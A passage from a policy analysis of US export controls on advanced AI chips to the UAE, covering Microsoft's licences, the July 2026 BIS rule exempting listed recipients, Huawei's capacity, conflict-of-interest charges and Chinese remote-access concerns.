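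Cases elsewhere show that the general risk is real. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gave an update on the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. EconoTimes describes it as an Nvidia chip diversion case and reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it. Ten days after the statement, Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

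Chinese demand is evidently strong enough to make large-scale evasion worthwhile, and US enforcement is short of resources. Dennis notes that the budget of the agency policing the trade is a fraction of the money involved. But evasion by shell companies and obscure intermediaries is a poor guide to how often chips leak from Microsoft, which has far more to lose from a violation.

Checks in the Gulf may become stricter anyway. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the CSIS study, told Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance there, including checking who is using its chips.

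### Would Huawei fill the gap?

Supporters of the exports argue that refusing them would also help China, because Huawei would take the market. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, defended Microsoft's deal with G42 on these grounds in June 2024, calling work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development" (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would have taken the opportunity if Microsoft had not.

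Huawei had few chips to sell outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

The 910C is also only roughly a third as fast as a GB300 GPU, performing about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second by outside estimates. Huawei's entire planned output of 910Cs for 2026 would therefore match about 190,000 GB300 GPUs. Huawei could not have come close to replacing the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the reported draft of the US–UAE agreement.

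Microsoft's own licences cover far fewer chips. About 24,000 Ascend 910Cs would match the computing power that the US government licensed in September 2025. That is 4 per cent of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026, so it could have supplied them by making Chinese customers wait. But those customers were already short of chips, and exports would have left fewer for China's AI developers.

Huawei's actual offers were even smaller. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had approached the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about selling them a few thousand chips of an older model, and that the UAE had shown no interest.

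The argument is weak for 2025 and 2026, because a refusal would mostly have left the UAE with less computing power. It is stronger for later years, because Huawei is increasing production and the UAE has maintained ties with the company outside G42. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which held 40 per cent of Khazna when CSIS visited, signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. If Washington had kept refusing licences, the UAE would have been a ready customer when Huawei's supply improved.

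### The conflict-of-interest charge

Democrats in Congress suspect that private money influenced the Trump administration's chip approvals. In June 2026 Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* highlighted a $500 million deal, backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. His representatives signed it four days before Trump took office. The Democrats list ten later acts that favoured the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule, the May 2025 agreement and the approval of G42's chips, but the list does not include Microsoft's licences. The White House had already denied any conflict of interest after the Wall Street Journal revealed the stake on 31 January. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) quotes its spokeswoman as saying that Trump's assets were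 "in a trust managed by his children". World Liberty called any connection with chip policy "100% false". The timing gives grounds for an investigation but does not prove that the investment changed a decision. The charge is also weaker for Microsoft than for G42, because the Biden administration had licensed Microsoft's chips for the UAE before the deal.

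## How the July 2026 rule removed the need for a licence

Since 10 July 2026 Microsoft has been able to bring advanced chips into the UAE without applying to BIS for a licence. On that day a BIS rule moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes NATO members and other close allies. The rule also named Microsoft among the companies that may receive the chips without a licence. It was published in the Federal Register four days later. BIS did not consult the public beforehand because the law exempts export control rules from that requirement.

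### Who can receive chips without a licence

The new country group alone would have freed most buyers in the UAE, because BIS was enforcing the chip licence requirement mainly in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule therefore keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts particular recipients. An exporter needs no licence if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. The list covers:

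- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Microsoft's approval has no end date. *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, by Eastland and King of Bloomberg, notes that there is also no cap on the number of chips. The eight American companies, but not G42 or Core42, can also use an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization for other sensitive goods, such as thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centres.

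Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centres, is not on the list. This probably makes no difference to Microsoft, because a builder or landlord that neither receives nor uses the chips is not a consignee or an end user. But Khazna would need a licence to import advanced chips for itself.

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which can normally review licence applications, have no guaranteed role. A former Commerce Department official said the new arrangement left no room for debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Earlier licences for companies such as G42 had been contentious.

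The law firm Covington points out that, for the most powerful chips, BIS now relies on the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had promised to repeal. Covington also notes that BIS wrote the exemption for approved recipients into the paragraph on less powerful chips but not into the one on chips like the GB300. It concludes from BIS's introduction to the July 2026 rule that the exemption applies to both. The omission is unlikely to cause Microsoft trouble, because the new list refers to both paragraphs.

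### One shipment before and after

Suppose Microsoft wants to send another 1,000 GB300s to its data centre in Ajman.

Before 10 July 2026, Microsoft had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence and name everyone involved. BIS presumed approval, but could take months to decide and could attach conditions. Under BIS's licensing regulations, a licence set a maximum quantity and value and normally lasted four years. Microsoft had to tell the other parties in writing which conditions applied to them, and keep the licence, supporting documents and shipping records. BIS could change, suspend or revoke the licence without notice.

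Under the rule, the government does not have to approve each shipment. The exporter must check that Microsoft is the ultimate consignee, that every end user is on the list, and that the shipment involves no use or user that part 744 of the EAR forbids. A shipment has no conditions of its own, so BIS cannot use it to demand a security audit or a new limit on customers.

The EAR still generally require exporters to keep their records for five years. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises companies to continue their full checks on recipients, uses and sanctions. BIS should therefore still be able to find out what Microsoft imported, but it loses any extra reporting that a licence required, such as the duty, set out in the paperwork that G42 showed CSIS, to report breaches.

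BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Companies buying billions of dollars' worth of chips benefit mainly from no longer having to wait for a licence or wonder whether BIS will grant one.

### What part 744 still forbids

Approval does not override part 744, which requires licences for certain dangerous uses and users wherever the goods are going. For example, the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent still applies in the UAE.

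Part 744 also covers some AI training. BIS announced in May 2025 that exporters might need a licence if they knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the chips to train a model for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Covington, the policy also applies to Americans whose services support such training, so it could apply to Microsoft's cloud business as well as its imports.

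The part 744 restriction is much narrower than the reported terms of Microsoft's 2024 licence. For example, a Chinese online retailer might want to rent Microsoft's chips in the UAE to train a shopping assistant. The 2024 licence reportedly barred such a retailer from accessing the chips and barred training on its behalf. Under part 744, Microsoft would need a licence only if it had reason to know that the model would also have one of the forbidden uses.

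### Whether the old conditions still apply

The GB300s that Microsoft imported under its September 2025 licences are probably no longer subject to their licence conditions either. Under the EAR's section on terminating licence conditions, exporters and foreign consignees "are no longer bound by these conditions" once the same goods can be shipped without a licence. On 10 July the UAE rule began allowing Microsoft to import GB300s without a licence. The same reasoning would apply to the A100s, H100s and H200s that it imported earlier.

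Microsoft would still be liable for any breach before that date. The chips also remain subject to the EAR, so Microsoft would need a licence to sell them to an unlisted Emirati company or send them to China.

This conclusion comes from the general regulation. The UAE rule does not mention existing licences, and those licences are secret. BIS could have obtained a separate promise from Microsoft that outlasts the licences, but there is no public evidence that it did.

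### Whether a cloud customer is an end user

The exemption applies only if all end users are on the list, so it matters whether Microsoft's cloud customers count as end users. If they did, Microsoft could not use the exemption for chips it planned to rent to an Emirati bank, because the bank is not on the list.

BIS defines an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported items. A cloud customer uses the chips but never receives them, so the natural reading is that only Microsoft is the end user.

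Older BIS opinions support this reading. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises three of them. In one, from 2009, BIS decided that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of data that a customer produced with it. In another, from 2014, it decided that letting customers run software online, without downloading it, was not an export of the software. However, the law firm warns that these opinions depend on their particular facts and are not a full set of rules for cloud services.

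This reading also makes practical sense. Microsoft says its Emirati data centres serve businesses and consumers across the country, almost none of whom are on the list. If each counted as an end user, the exemption would be nearly useless for the companies it names. Still, the rule does not specify how "all end users" applies to cloud services, and the older opinions dealt with different questions.

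### Why the US government changed the rule

BIS gave three main reasons for the rule: the UAE's military ties with the United States, its help against Iran, and its investment. The US government had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS said the country had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. This is far above the White House's figure for 2023 and may include money the UAE has only promised. BIS also said in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI spending at home with investment in American data centres.

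BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. But the UAE is the only member of A:5 that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5. This suggests that the upgrade was mainly a reward for an ally, since BIS did not apply the usual test.

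### The war and the data centres

The war that helped the UAE win easier access to chips also made it a riskier place to put them. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026), Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

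It is unclear whether Iran damaged any of Microsoft's data centres. Just Security names only Amazon's among those hit.

The war also weakened the commercial case for building in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model cited by Just Security. If the war adds a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5 per cent of the investment, as the article assumes, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Microsoft has other reasons to build there, including Emirati customers who must keep their data in the country, but it may not import many more chips even without the licence requirement.

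### Does the rule let China in?

Just Security argues that the rule removes the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because the US government had imposed those limits through licences that no longer apply. It adds that the government now has less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights from theft.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected similar criticism on 19 July. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported that he was responding to "inaccurate" commentary. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), he said the company had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft and would not relax them. He called its physical and digital security a "gold standard".

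Just Security is largely right about the law. The licence conditions have probably lapsed, and part 744 forbids much less. Al Kaissi was describing what Core42 intends to do, which could stay the same. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive, and G42 had already complained to CSIS that it was losing customers because of compliance. BIS could punish a breach of a licence condition, but if Core42 abandons a promise, the only obvious penalties are removing it from the list or letting its approval expire.

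Microsoft's contract with G42 is a stronger safeguard, because it does not depend on the licences and the rule does not cancel it. The contract reportedly forbids G42 to let Chinese firms train models with Microsoft's technology. But it does not govern what Microsoft itself sells to Chinese customers from the UAE. The main limits on those sales are now part 744, Microsoft's own policies and its wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

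Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". He also expected exports to worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, welcomed the rule as a way to keep an ally using American technology. Cerebras stands to gain, since G42 has sought to buy its chips.

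### Senator Warren's objection

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision a "corrupt deal" on the day BIS announced it. She linked the decision to Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026).

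Warren's letter to Lutnick of 5 August, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), focuses more on how the government made the decision. It cites a Politico report that career staff had warned of security risks and that the administration overruled them. Warren asked for any analysis of the risk that people linked to China's military could access G42's chips, and asked whether the departments of Defense, State and Energy had raised concerns. These questions are worth answering whatever role the cryptocurrency deal played, because BIS's published reasons contain no assessment of remote access.

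The letter overstates the exemption when it says that G42 gained licence-free access to chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology", because the rule exempts G42 only for advanced computing items. Warren directs her criticism at G42 and its affiliates, and neither document objects to Microsoft's approval.

House Democrats have asked similar questions. According to Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, Kessler told a July hearing that he had not taken part in conversations about the UAE's export restrictions with the Trump family or representatives of its cryptocurrency company.

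### G42's search for American owners

G42 has until 6 April 2027 to become a US company or apply to stay on the list. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Creating a new US entity is another option, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*. Two days before reporting the sale talks, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also discussing raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI.

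The rule does not define a "U.S. company", so it is unclear whether a new American holding company would be enough or whether Americans would have to own most of G42. Even becoming a U.S. company might not be enough, because under the note attached to the list, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, whoever owns the company by then.

A majority sale would give the US government more oversight of G42 and could reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's influence, which was one reason officials distrusted the company. It would not by itself show who a cloud customer was working for.

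Microsoft's approval does not depend on what happens to G42. If G42 lost its place on the list, it could probably still rent computing power from Microsoft, as long as cloud customers do not count as end users. The deadline therefore gives the US government more influence over the chips G42 owns than over its use of chips rented from Microsoft.

### Later moves in Congress and at BIS

The Remote Access Security Act would close much of the gap by letting BIS require licences for using controlled chips over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. By August it had stalled in the Senate, according to the company blog TIMEWELL. Even if it became law, BIS would have to decide which chips, customers and countries to cover, and could exempt the UAE.

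Warren is also sponsoring the Chip Security Act with the Republican Tom Cotton. It would direct the commerce secretary to require security mechanisms for advanced chips. These might help locate stolen chips but would do less about customers who use the chips remotely. Eastland and King reported in July that the White House and the chip industry had strongly opposed the bills to tighten chip controls.

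CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* shows that the list of approved recipients was still part of the EAR in late August. BIS's November rule on remote access did not extend to the UAE.
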